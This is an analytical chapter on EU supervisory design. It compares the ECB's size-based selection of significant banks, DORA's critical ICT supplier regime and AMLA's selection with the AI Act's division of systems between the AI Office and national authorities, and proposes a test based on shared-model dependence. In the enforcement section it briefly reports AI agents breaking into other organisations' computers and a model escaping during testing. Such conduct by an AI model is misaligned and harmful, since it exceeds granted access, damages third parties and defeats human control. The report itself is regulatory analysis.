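Local knowledge may work differently than it does in banking, because the AI Office can require access to a model, while a national authority mostly sees the products built on it. The centre may therefore be more likely to find a fault in the model. If the probabilities in the first example were reversed, the expected gain with a home loss of 20 would be 40 under the central supervisor and zero under the national one. With a home loss of 35, the gains would be 52 and 26. People who know Irish employers and applicants may still be better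 at finding a fault that appears only in hotel recruitment in Ireland. Enforcement records cannot settle this yet, because the Commission's power to test models is new and the duties for recruitment tools are not in force.

Whether national authorities will favour home firms is also untested. A bank failure can deprive a region of credit and many jobs, and correcting a recruitment tool rarely threatens as much. Most states have no large model developer to protect, though they may have many small firms that build on foreign models. The American finding about resources seems more likely to apply in the EU, because member states have been slow to set up their authorities. Centralising supervision would not by itself solve the lack of resources, because the AI Office's model evaluation unit is also small.

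Uniform standards are easier to justify for models than for their uses. A fix to a model can reach every country at once, and 27 national authorities with power over the same model could order conflicting changes. But a central rule on how employers should use a recruitment tool could fit some countries badly, because hiring practices, languages and employment law differ between them.

Carletti and colleagues intend their framework to apply to other hierarchies of supervisors, and its central premise, that the central supervisor relies on local ones for information, partly holds here. The AI Office can test a model itself, but rejected applicants complain to national authorities. Those authorities have little reason to hold back evidence if a foreign developer will pay for the repair, but more if the AI Office might take the model off the market, along with the products of dozens of domestic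 firms.

If central supervision covered only the most widely shared models, firms with risky uses might move to models it didn't cover, much as risky borrowers shifted in Germany. That would weaken supervision of those firms, but it would also leave fewer products exposed to the same fault.

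## How European banking law decides which banks the centre supervises

If supervision is split between central and national supervisors, there has to be a rule for deciding who handles which cases. The SSM sorts banks mainly by size, and has done so long enough to show the strengths and weaknesses of a size test.

A bank's classification determines who supervises it from day to day, but some tasks stay at one level for all banks. The ECB grants and withdraws every bank's licence and vets buyers of large stakes in any bank. National authorities remain responsible for consumer protection and for preventing money laundering, even at the largest banks.

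### The criteria

The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) No 1024/2013* (2013) is the SSM's founding regulation, and the ECB added detailed rules in its Framework Regulation of 2014. Together they provide five grounds for treating a bank as significant, and one is enough:

- Its assets exceed €30 billion.
- Its assets exceed 20% of its home country's GDP, unless they are below €5 billion.
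- It is one of the three most significant banks in its country.
- It has banking subsidiaries in more than one participating country, and a large part of its assets or liabilities is abroad. The Framework Regulation requires more than 20%, and total assets above €5 billion.
- It has requested or received money directly from the European Stability Mechanism, the euro area's rescue fund.

The ECB can choose whether to supervise a bank on the ground of its cross-border activity. A national supervisor can also nominate a bank it considers important to the domestic economy, and the ECB then decides after a full assessment of the bank, including its balance sheet.

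The first two grounds combine into a single threshold that depends on the size of the country. If G is the country's GDP in billions of euros, the threshold in billions is

T = min{30, max{5, 0.2G}}.

In a country with a GDP of €80 billion, for example, a bank becomes significant at €16 billion in assets. The threshold is €5 billion where GDP is below €25 billion, and €30 billion where it is above €150 billion.

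Three invented banks show how the grounds work together. None has subsidiaries abroad or has asked for rescue money.

| Bank | Assets | Home GDP | Assets as a share of GDP | Rank at home | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property lender | €28 billion | €600 billion | 4.7% | 9th | Less significant |
| Savings bank | €9 billion | €40 billion | 22.5% | 4th | Significant |
| Island bank | €4 billion | €15 billion | 26.7% | 2nd | Significant |

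The savings bank qualifies for ECB supervision because its assets exceed 20% of GDP. The island bank is too small to meet that test, but it qualifies as one of the three largest banks in its country. The property lender meets none of the tests, even if it has doubled its loans to developers in two years while the other two lend cautiously. The ECB could supervise it if it bought banks in two other participating countries and moved more than a fifth of its assets abroad.

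### How a bank gains and loses the status

The ECB repeats the assessment every year, using figures from the end of the previous year. Its *Significance Assessment* (2025) used balance sheets from 31 December 2024, and the results took effect on 1 January 2026. A bank that outgrew the threshold in 2024 could therefore have stayed with its national supervisor throughout 2025. No bank moved between the two groups in that review.

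A bank becomes significant the first time it meets a size, economic or cross-border test, but it normally loses that status only after failing all of them for three years in a row. The Estonian group AS LHV was partway through those three years when its assets again exceeded 20% of GDP at the end of 2024. This interrupted the count, so LHV stayed significant (ECB, 2025). The three-year rule avoids moving banks back and forth between supervisors, and the founding regulation allows a change of status only for "substantial and non-transitory" reasons.

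A takeover or sale can change a bank's status between yearly reviews, even if its lending stays the same, because the ECB assesses whole banking groups. Mizuho Trust & Banking (Luxembourg) became significant in October 2025 when State Street's European bank bought it, and the ECB began supervising it a month later. Banco Europeo de Finanzas lost that status that autumn, after the Spanish bank Unicaja sold it to a bank in Andorra. According to the ECB's *Changes to the list of significant supervised entities from last update* (2026), CREDITAS B.V. became significant in June 2026 by buying control of a Maltese banking group that the ECB already supervised.

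The Framework Regulation's part on *Determining the status of a supervised entity as significant or less significant* requires the ECB to consult the national supervisor before each decision and to give the bank its reasons. A bank that objects has a month to ask a separate ECB board for a review, and it can also go to court.

The ECB can take over supervision of a less significant bank, so the numerical test alone does not decide which banks it supervises. The ECB was already supervising Revolut's European holding company and RBS Holdings under this power when their assets passed the thresholds. It also used the power to keep supervising the Lithuanian bank Artea after Artea dropped out of its country's top three.

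At the start of 2026 the ECB directly supervised 112 banking groups, which contained 820 entities. Counting each group once, there were 1,828 less significant banks in the third quarter of 2025, according to the ECB's annual report on supervision. The ECB also gives a figure of 2,139, which probably counts members of some groups separately. The less significant banks held roughly 15% of banking assets, so the 112 groups, about 6% of the total number of banks and groups, held the other 85%.

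Most banks classed as significant would qualify on size alone. Of the 111 that reported figures for the end of 2025, only 17 had assets below €30 billion (ECB, 2026).

### The L-Bank case

A bank above a threshold can ask to stay with its national supervisor because of "particular circumstances". This exception applies to the tests of size and national importance and to the rule on the three largest banks, but not to banks that have sought help from the European Stability Mechanism.

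Landeskreditbank Baden-Württemberg (L-Bank), a development bank owned by the German state of Baden-Württemberg, tried to use the exception. Its assets exceeded €30 billion, and in June 2014 the ECB told it that it would be classified as significant. L-Bank replied that German authorities could supervise it well enough. The ECB disagreed, and its review board found the decision lawful. L-Bank sued, but the EU's General Court ruled against it in May 2017 (case T-122/15), and the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld that ruling in *Landeskreditbank Baden-Württemberg* (2019), case C-450/17 P.

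The main dispute was over what L-Bank had to prove. L-Bank argued that it should be classed as less significant if national supervision would achieve the regulation's aims at least as well as ECB supervision, because EU institutions should not do more than their aims require. The courts held that a bank must show that national supervision would achieve those aims better. L-Bank had mostly argued that national supervision would be sufficient, so the judges treated those arguments as irrelevant. L-Bank also claimed that German supervision would be better because of the variety of laws and authorities the bank dealt with, but the Court of Justice called that bare statement "manifestly insufficient".

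The ECB must also interpret the exception strictly and apply it to one bank or group at a time, so it could not exempt development banks as a category. It held that a bank's risk profile is irrelevant to whether the bank is significant, and did not accept that a low-risk bank should be treated differently.

National authorities that supervise less significant banks are helping the ECB carry out its own tasks, under its control. L-Bank argued that the ECB had exclusive competence only over significant banks, and that national authorities kept their own competence over the others. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this because the founding regulation gives the ECB exclusive competence for the listed supervisory tasks over "all" banks.

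This helps explain why L-Bank had to prove so much. Because the competence belongs to the ECB, a bank above the thresholds must show why another authority should supervise it. If national authorities had kept their own competence, the ECB might have had to justify each bank it took from them.

### What a size test gets right and wrong

A bank can work out from its accounts and a few public figures whether it is likely to be significant. It can also plan for a change in status, since the ECB acts on figures that are about a year old. The L-Bank judgments make the outcome more predictable because they leave banks little room to negotiate.

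Selecting banks by size has another advantage for a central supervisor, because total assets are much harder to misjudge than risk. To select banks by risk, the ECB would need to know which less significant banks were risky, and it would depend heavily on national supervisors to tell it. If those supervisors were lenient, as Haselmann and colleagues found that German ones had been towards large banks, the riskiest banks might look safe and remain under national supervision.

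A significant bank also cannot escape central supervision by shrinking for a single year-end, because it has to stay below the thresholds for three years. Splitting its business among subsidiaries does not help either, because the ECB assesses the group as a whole. But the three-year rule does not stop a bank just below €30 billion from avoiding central supervision. Such a bank could grow more slowly, or sell some loans before the end of each year, and never become significant.

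The main weakness of choosing banks by size is that size is a poor measure of risk. A large bank usually does more damage if it fails, but it is not necessarily more likely to fail. Colliard's model suggests that size is also a poor guide to where central supervision helps most. In the founding regulation, the Council of the European Union extended the ECB's powers to all banks on the grounds that smaller banks can also threaten financial stability.

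The thresholds also treat each banking group separately. Forty unrelated banks in a large country, each with €2 billion in assets, could fail together if they had all lent to the same kind of property developer. They would have €80 billion between them, but none would count as significant by size. A similar test for AI firms would leave the ten-person Lithuanian firm with its national authority even if dozens of equally small firms had built recruitment tools on the same model.

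A fixed threshold has very different effects across countries, depending on how concentrated their banking is. Less significant banks hold more than a third of domestic banking assets in Germany, Austria, Luxembourg and Malta, but 5.1% in Greece, 3.7% in Belgium and 1.5% in France. Germany and Austria together have 77% of all less significant banks. So a French depositor's bank is much more likely to be under direct ECB supervision than a German depositor's, for reasons that have little to do with how safe the banks are.

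### Sorting the significant banks

The ECB could not give the same attention to every bank it supervised directly, so it sorted them into five clusters, with a separate one for banks whose head office was outside the SSM area. A bank's cluster depended on its size, complexity, external risk rating, geographic spread and links to other banks, and on how complicated it was to supervise. The cluster largely determined how many people supervised the bank. The average team had the equivalent of 43.6 full-time staff in cluster 1 and 4.8 in cluster 5.

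The European Court of Auditors warned in 2016 that this method might underestimate the importance of banks that were small by euro-area standards but vital to their own economies. The invented island bank, for example, is significant because it is the second-largest in its country, but it would probably end up in a low cluster because it is small next to a bank with €500 billion in assets. The ECB could move such a bank to a higher cluster, but the auditors found that it had done so only a few times.

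The data behind the clusters were also out of date. An internal ECB review in December 2015 found that nobody had updated them since 2013, and at the time of the audit the ECB had no procedure for reviewing them. A bank might have grown or run into trouble without any change to its cluster. Even with current data, risk would have had little effect on staffing. A riskier bank got a longer list of supervisory tasks, but its team did not necessarily get the people to carry them out, and the problem was worst in the lower clusters. The auditors recommended that the ECB review the method periodically and use the latest information on each bank.

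The ECB has since changed how it divides this work. Under the multi-year approach described in its annual report for 2025, banks with stable and simpler risk profiles may get fewer or less frequent assessments, while riskier or more systemically important banks get fuller ones. This could free staff for the banks that need them most. Whether it helps the island bank depends on what the ECB means by systemic importance, since a bank can be essential to one small country but barely matter to the euro area.

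## How the EU AI Act divides systems between the AI Office and national authorities

When the AI Office supervises an AI system, it is usually because the same company made both the system and the model it runs on, regardless of how many users the system has. The ECB's direct supervision of a bank, by contrast, is usually based on the bank's size.

### The rule since July 2026

Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission sole responsibility for enforcing the duties on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. The July 2026 amendment replaced Article 75(1), which deals with systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an online edition by the American non-profit Future of Life Institute, contains the new text, which makes the AI Office "exclusively competent" for two groups of systems.

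The first group contains systems built on a GPAI model when the same provider developed the model and the system, or when their providers belong to the same undertaking. "Undertaking" is a term from EU competition law for a single economic unit, typically a parent company and the subsidiaries it controls. The second group contains systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine, regardless of who made the model. The Commission designates these services under the EU's Digital Services Act because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

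Four kinds of system stay with national authorities even though they would otherwise belong to the first group:

- Systems related to products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, toys and lifts.
- Systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply and road traffic.
- Systems that law enforcement authorities, border authorities or financial institutions provide, within the limits of Article 74(6). For a bank, that article covers high-risk systems directly connected with its financial services, and assigns them to the national financial supervisor.
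- Systems for the administration of justice.

The AI Office supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the system's provider or belongs to the same undertaking as the provider. So an Irish authority would supervise how an Irish hotel chain uses a recruitment tool, even if the model's developer supplied the tool and the AI Office supervised that developer.

### Six systems sorted

| System | Supervisor of its provider | Reason |
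|---|---|---|
| A model developer's own chatbot | AI Office | One provider made the model and the system |
| An independent firm's recruitment tool on the same model | National authority | Different undertakings |
| A bank's own credit scorer | National financial supervisor | Different undertakings, or the exception for finance |
| An assistant inside a very large platform | AI Office | It is part of the platform |
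| The model developer's own system for running an electricity grid | National authority | Exception for critical infrastructure |
| A recruitment tool from a firm that has substantially modified the model | Probably the AI Office | The firm counts as provider of both model and system |

The AI Office supervises the model in every case where the model is general-purpose. The developer of the grid system therefore has two supervisors for one product, even though it made the whole product itself.

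Most banks will not need the exception for finance, because they build on other companies' models and so fall outside the first group. The exception matters for a bank that trains its own foundation model. If that bank built both a credit scorer and a recruitment tool on the model, the recruitment tool would have no direct connection with its financial services. Apparently, the AI Office would then supervise the recruitment tool and the financial supervisor would supervise the credit scorer.

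The rule for platforms can also divide supervision unexpectedly. If LinkedIn, a designated platform, built the Lithuanian firm's tool into its service, the AI Office would supervise the Lithuanian firm. But if LinkedIn only used the tool, without putting its own name on it, LinkedIn would be a deployer from a different undertaking than the Lithuanian firm. On the wording of Article 75(1), a national authority would supervise LinkedIn's use of the tool, while the Commission would continue to supervise LinkedIn under the Digital Services Act.

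The sixth case depends on the fine-tuning threshold in the Commission's 2025 guidelines, which is a third of the computation used to train the original model. A small firm could reach it by fine-tuning a small model. If the original took 3 × 10²³ operations to train, the threshold is 10²³. A rented chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 70,000 hours, costing about €175,000 at €2.50 an hour. If the resulting model was still general-purpose, the firm would be the provider of both model and tool, and on a straightforward reading, supervision of the tool would move from the national authority to the AI Office. Few firms would do this to change supervisor, since they would also take on a model provider's duties.

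### One fault, two supervisors

Suppose the model's developer also sells a recruitment tool, and both it and the Lithuanian tool give low scores to people who learned the language late. The AI Office can examine the developer's tool and the model together, while the Lithuanian authority can examine only the Lithuanian tool. Two applicants with the same complaint would have to take it to different supervisors, and neither could tell why from the job advertisement.

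If the developer then bought the Lithuanian firm, supervision of the tool would move to the AI Office without any change to the tool. Buying only a fifth of the shares would probably not have this effect, because a small stake does not usually give control. If one of the developer's subsidiaries built a tool on a rival's model, a national authority would supervise that tool. Replacing the model, which is one way to correct an inherited fault, can therefore change the supervisor. Article 75(1) does not deal with a tool that sends some tasks to its owner's model and others to a rival's.

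The first group has no size test. A start-up with twenty employees that runs a chatbot on its own small GPAI model comes under the AI Office, while a recruitment company that scores ten million applicants a year using another provider's model does not.

There are good reasons for such a rule. A supervisor that already knows the model is well placed to examine the products its developer builds on it, and a company that made both the model and the product cannot blame another company for a fault. Ownership is also usually easier to establish than risk. Model developers' own chatbots are among the most widely used AI systems, so the rule brings much of the market under central supervision without requiring a small office in Brussels to supervise thousands of minor tools.

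The case for central supervision is arguably stronger when different companies make the model and the tool. A developer that owns both can correct whichever is easier. Independent firms may blame each other, and the rule puts them under different supervisors, with the AI Office responsible for the model and a national authority for the tool. Harm abroad also doesn't depend on who owns the tool. If a fault in the model deprives 100,000 people of an interview, 10,000 through the developer's own tool and 90,000 through thirty independent tools, the only tool the AI Office supervises is the developer's, which accounts for a tenth of the harm.

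The AI Office can still act against the developer over the model, but only if the developer has broken one of a model provider's duties. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), a firm like the Lithuanian one can complain about breaches of the duties on documentation, information for downstream firms and copyright. For the most advanced models, it can also complain about breaches of the duties to evaluate and reduce systemic risks. None of these duties directly requires a model to score job applicants fairly. The firm might argue that the developer had failed to document a known limitation. If the model was among the most advanced, the firm might also argue that the developer had neglected a threat to fundamental rights, which the Commission counts among the systemic risks. For a smaller model with accurate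 documentation, there might be no breach for the AI Office to pursue.

### How the rule changed between 2024 and 2026

The 2024 Act gave the AI Office power to supervise a system whose provider had also developed the model, but did not call that power exclusive. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to make it exclusive and extend it to systems in very large platforms and search engines. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) described this as a step towards further centralisation. The proposal left AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, with national authorities, and left the details of the AI Office's enforcement powers to a later Commission act.

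Governments then negotiated in the Council, where the presidency circulated at least three compromise texts. The last was the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). On 13 May 2026 the member states' representatives confirmed a compromise with Parliament. The amendment became law on 8 July and entered into force on 27 July.

The proposal put the AI Office in charge of systems when the same provider developed both the model and the system. The final text extends this to models and systems developed by the same undertaking, so a developer cannot leave the AI Office's remit by moving its chatbot into a subsidiary. But it also returns critical infrastructure, finance, policing, border control and justice to national authorities.

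The legislators gave their reasons in the recitals to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). They wanted the AI Office to supervise systems linked to the models it already supervised, both for coherence and because of those systems' reach. They included the platforms because the Commission already supervised them under the Digital Services Act, and because platforms of that size can cause large and complex harms to society. They justified the exceptions by pointing to areas with "specific sectoral supervision". The recitals are a joint text of Parliament and the Council, so they do not show which of the two wanted each exception.

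The exception for finance fits the argument from local knowledge fairly well, because a financial supervisor already knows how its banks lend. The exception for critical infrastructure is harder to judge. A national energy regulator knows its grid much better than the AI Office does, but European grids are connected, and a failure in one country can spread to its neighbours. A national supervisor that considered only domestic losses would do too little to prevent such failures.

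The law also limits how far the Commission can combine its two roles in supervising a platform. Officials are to start from the risk assessments and audits that the platform has already produced under the Digital Services Act. But they may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, issued Joint Opinion 1/2026 on the proposal on 20 January 2026. The legislators confirmed in the final recitals that the EDPS, not the AI Office, supervises the AI systems that EU institutions use.

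The AI Office needs staff for its new tasks. The amended Act entitles it to "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the normal budget procedure. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise GPAI models.

### What the AI Office can do about a system

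The AI Office has all the powers of a national market surveillance authority over the systems in its remit, and Articles 75a to 75c add to those powers and limit them. It can ask a company for information by simple request, which the company may decline, or by decision, which the company must answer. A company that gives a misleading answer to a simple request risks a fine. The AI Office can also order the company to give access to a system, explain how it works and keep relevant data.

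If national law requires a judge's permission to inspect a company's premises, the AI Office must apply for it. The judge may check that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not question whether it is necessary or demand the AI Office's case file. Only the Court of Justice can review whether the AI Office's decision was lawful.

A company under investigation can offer commitments, for example to retrain a chatbot and have outsiders test it. The AI Office can make these commitments binding and close the case. It can reopen the case if the facts change, or if the company breaks its commitments or supplied incomplete or misleading information. If the case is not closed through commitments, the AI Office must send the company its preliminary findings before deciding that it committed a breach.

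The maximum fine for most breaches is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, the same as for model providers. The maximum is €35 million or 7% for practices the Act prohibits, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving misleading information. For small firms, each maximum is the lower of the two figures.

The AI Office can also impose a daily penalty on a company that refuses an inspection, withholds information or ignores an order. The limit is awkwardly worded but is most naturally read as 5% of average daily turnover. For a company with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year, or €100 million a day, the limit would be €5 million a day. At that rate, the penalties would take 219 days to equal the maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover, as they would for any company large enough for the percentage to apply. A rich company could afford to resist for some months. The AI Office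 can also charge a company the full cost of the work made necessary by the company's breach, which may slightly ease the Office's shortage of money.

The AI Office has five years to impose a fine, counted from the end of a continuing breach. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft regulation that the Commission published on 12 October 2026. Any of six investigative steps would restart this period, up to a total of ten years. Companies would see the evidence against them only through outside advisers. The Commission took comments until 9 November and planned to adopt the rules by the end of the year.

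Cases about models follow a separate procedure. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) sets out the rules, in force since 10 August 2026, for testing models and fining their providers. If a developer's chatbot and its underlying model were both non-compliant, the AI Office would apparently have to follow both the procedure for systems and the one for models.

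### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has used its new powers on models first. On 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining them, it sent formal requests for information to model providers. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, reports that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their extra duties. Mätzler had found the AI Office very cooperative until then, but the requests suggested that it now expected companies to have their documentation ready.

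The requests followed a summer in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into other organisations' computers. The incidents included the OpenAI intrusion at Hugging Face and a case in which an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told providers to get their models under control and mentioned recall as a last resort.

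By October the Commission was investigating both companies, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026) reports that both had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office had found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

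The two cases may depend on whether the Act applies at all, rather than on how it divides supervision between the AI Office and national authorities. The Act exempts research and testing done before a product reaches the market, and lawyers whom Constantin cites argue that this puts the companies' tests outside the AI Office's reach. If they are right, no supervisor could use the Act against a model that escaped during a test, even if it caused damage outside the laboratory.

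None of these steps tests the AI Office's powers over systems under Article 75, which have had little to apply to so far. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists two sets of rules for systems that supervisors could enforce from August: the prohibited practices and the transparency rules. The transparency rules require, for example, that a chatbot tell users they are talking to a machine. The AI Office and national authorities each enforce both sets against the systems within their own remit. On 2 December 2026, the amendment added a ban on systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

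Most duties on high-risk systems start much later, on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by then will be exempt until its maker significantly changes the design, although systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by August 2030. If the Lithuanian firm starts selling its tool before December 2027 and doesn't change the design, the national authority may have no high-risk duties to enforce against it for years. The amendment does not specify whether replacing the underlying model with a newer version counts as a significant change. If it does count, one update from the model's developer could bring dozens of independent tools, each supervised by a national authority, under the high-risk rules at about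 the same time.

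## Selecting by dependence on a shared supplier

The bank thresholds are based on a bank's size, and Article 75(1) of the AI Act depends mainly on whether the model and the system have the same owner. Neither accounts for how many other firms rely on the same supplier.

### How a model differs from a bank

The SSM assesses banks one group at a time, which makes sense because a bank's assets roughly indicate how much its creditors could lose if it failed. But a recruitment firm's assets are almost useless for estimating how many people its tool could wrongly reject. The model developer's accounts are no more useful, because the harm happens in other firms' products, to applicants who have no contract with the developer.

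Problems also spread differently among banks than among AI products that share a model. One bank's losses reach another through loans between them or through panicking depositors, so a supervisor may have time to contain the damage. A fault in a model is present from the start, or from the day of an update, in every product that runs on it. It can also go unnoticed for a long time because the products keep working.

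Requiring AI developers to hold more capital would not help much either. Capital is the usual protection against a bank's hidden losses, and a supervisor can require more of it without knowing where those losses are. A developer with more capital could pay more compensation, but the tools built on its model would keep rejecting the same applicants.

In these respects a model is more like a bank's technology supplier than like a bank. A cloud company may run important systems for hundreds of banks, and when it fails, small banks lose service along with large ones.

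### How the EU identifies critical suppliers

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, was written with shared suppliers in mind. Three EU bodies decide which suppliers are critical to finance: the European Banking Authority (EBA), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), and a third authority for insurance and pensions.

Article 31 of DORA sets four criteria. They are the disruption that a large failure at the supplier would cause, the importance of its customers, their reliance on it for critical or important functions, and the difficulty of replacing it. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024) turns these into a numerical first stage, and a supplier must meet every condition:

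- In at least one category of financial firm, such as insurers, it supports critical or important functions at 10% or more of the firms, and those firms hold 10% or more of the category's assets.
- Its customers include a bank that regulators class as important to the global financial system, or three banks important to their own economies, or one such bank with a particularly high score.
- It also serves systemically important firms other than banks. One is enough if it is market infrastructure such as a clearing house; otherwise there must be three.
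- At least 10% of the firms in a category have no alternative supplier with enough capacity, or would find it very difficult to move to one.

Suppose a supplier serves 30 of 200 insurers, or 15% of the firms. If those 30 hold €400 billion of the category's €5 trillion in assets, the supplier reaches only 8% of the assets and fails the first condition. One more customer with €150 billion in assets would raise that share to 11%.

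For suppliers that pass, the authorities then judge factors such as how badly an interruption would hurt customers and how much those customers depend on one another. They assess a corporate group as a whole. They also count subcontractors, so a model developer could qualify even if banks buy its model only as part of another company's software. DORA excludes in-house suppliers, and suppliers that work in a single member state for financial firms active only there.

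### What the Lead Overseer may do

The Lead Overseer for each critical supplier is whichever of the three authorities is responsible for the group of customers with the most assets, so a supplier used mainly by large banks would normally answer to the EBA. The Lead Overseer can demand documents, investigate, inspect premises and recommend changes, for example to how the supplier installs security updates. Suppliers pay the full cost of this work through fees.

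A supplier that withholds information or resists an inspection faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. The maximum total is about 1.8 days' turnover, or 0.5% of a year's. The AI Act's daily limit appears to be five times as high.

A supplier faces no penalty for rejecting a recommendation, but it has 60 days to accept it or explain why not. If it does not reply or its explanation is inadequate, the Lead Overseer must normally publish its name. Only the financial firms' supervisors can order a firm to suspend its use of the service or end the contract, and only as a last resort. These supervisors are national authorities in most cases and the ECB for significant banks. If they respond inconsistently, the Lead Overseer can send them a non-binding opinion.

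The Lead Overseer examines the supplier, while the customers' own supervisors hold the strongest powers. Those supervisors also keep their ordinary work, because financial firms remain fully responsible for the risks of the technology they buy. EBA's *DORA oversight* page describes the central regime as a complement to existing supervision. However, once the Lead Overseer has adopted its yearly plan for a supplier, national authorities may take measures concerning that supplier only with the Lead Overseer's agreement.

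Suppliers based outside the EU are also harder to supervise. Financial firms may use a critical supplier from outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within a year of its designation. But the Lead Overseer can inspect premises outside the EU only if the supplier consents and the foreign authority does not object. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that the first list included some EU subsidiaries but that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited. Supervisors would have the same difficulty with a model developer whose staff and computers are in California.

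DORA mainly concerns whether a service is secure and available. A model that runs perfectly but gives unfairly low credit scores to recent immigrants would not obviously fail on either count. DORA is therefore a better precedent for choosing whom to supervise than for deciding what to check.

### The suppliers chosen so far

The authorities published their first list of critical suppliers on 18 November 2025. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how they collected data from financial firms, worked with the firms' supervisors to assess suppliers, and gave those they judged critical a chance to respond. The 19 suppliers on the list include large cloud companies, data centre operators, network providers and makers of financial software, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025).

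None of the listed companies is a specialist model developer. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) notes that the list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft but not Anthropic or OpenAI. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also develop foundation models, so some oversight of model developers already exists, though the three companies' importance as cloud suppliers is enough to explain their selection.

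Officials indicated at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) links this prospect to financial firms' growing dependence on AI. The officials gave no timetable and announced no new designation.

Britain has a similar regime, in which the Treasury chooses the suppliers. In November 2026 it named five more, including BlackRock and Bloomberg, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

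It is too early to say whether central oversight has made suppliers more reliable. There is better evidence that unreliable suppliers are a real problem. According to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026), DORA's first annual report attributed a third of technology failures to outside suppliers.

### Selecting risky firms that work across borders

The EU selects firms differently for anti-money-laundering supervision. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1620* (2024) created the Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) and gave it direct supervision of selected financial firms, including crypto-asset companies. Transparency International EU's *EU legislative framework on obliged entities* (2026) explains that these are high-risk institutions operating in at least six member states. National supervisors still handle the other firms, under AMLA's oversight.

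AMLA will begin directly supervising 40 groups or firms in January 2028, according to Frattini's *Direct Supervisory Powers of the New European Anti-Money Laundering Authority*. Choosing them requires rating each candidate's risk, and AMLA's *RTS on risk assessment to select institutions for direct supervision* (2025) sets out a draft method.

AMLA's selection criteria fit the theoretical case for central supervision, which rests on harm abroad, better than a size threshold does. They also suit money laundering, where the risk depends a good deal on a firm's own customers and controls. But AMLA, like the SSM, selects firms individually. A careful firm that sells in two countries would stay with its national authority even if its product had the same fault as hundreds of others built on the same foundation model.

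### Three tests applied to one model

Suppose there are 1,000 high-risk AI systems on the market in 20 countries. Of these, 300 are built on one foundation model, each by a different small firm. The model's developer, a large company, sells another five built on the same model. The remaining 695 each come from a different firm. The table shows what a central supervisor would receive from this group under three tests.

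| Test | What goes to the centre | How many of the 300 go |
|---|---|---|
| Size: the provider's turnover exceeds €1 billion | The developer's five systems | None |
| Common ownership of model and system | The developer's five systems | None |
| Dependence: at least 10% of high-risk systems use the model | The model and its developer | None, but the centre examines the part they share |

The size test and the ownership test give the same result here, and both miss every independent system. The centre might still find the fault in the developer's own products, but probably not if those are chatbots and the fault appears only in recruitment.

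An AMLA-style rule would do slightly better. If 12 of the 300 systems were on sale in six or more countries and looked risky, the central supervisor would oversee those 12. It could compare them and might notice the shared fault if it asked which model they used.

National authorities are badly placed to notice the pattern. Suppose that each of the 20 is responsible for 50 systems, 15 of them on the shared model, and inspects five a year at random. If an inspection of an affected system reveals the fault half the time, the 20 authorities together would find it about 15 times a year. But only about one authority in six would find it more than once. The others would find it once or not at all, so they would have little reason to suspect the model.

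The dependence test leaves all 300 systems with national authorities, as DORA does with a critical supplier's customers. Moving the systems to the centre along with the model would give the AI Office's 36 model evaluators more than eight extra systems each, in fields they may know little about.

The AI Act already puts every general-purpose model under the AI Office, however few firms use it. A dependence test would give the Office a reason to examine this model before others and to look for faults that matter in recruitment. Annex XIII of the Act contains a limited test of this kind. It presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU, which is one factor the Commission can weigh in deciding whether the model poses systemic risk. A model with 300 business customers would fall far below that threshold, even if those customers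 made nearly a third of all high-risk systems.

Copying DORA's thresholds would not work either. The 300 firms are well over 10% of all firms. But if they have €2 million in assets each and the firms behind the other 700 systems average €50 million per system, the 300 hold only 1.7% of the assets, and they probably include no systemically important firm. The model would then fail three of DORA's four conditions, even though it underlies 30% of the systems.

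A better measure would be the number of people the systems affect. If each of the 300 assesses 20,000 people a year and each of the others 50,000, the shared model is used in 6 million of 41 million assessments, or about 15%.

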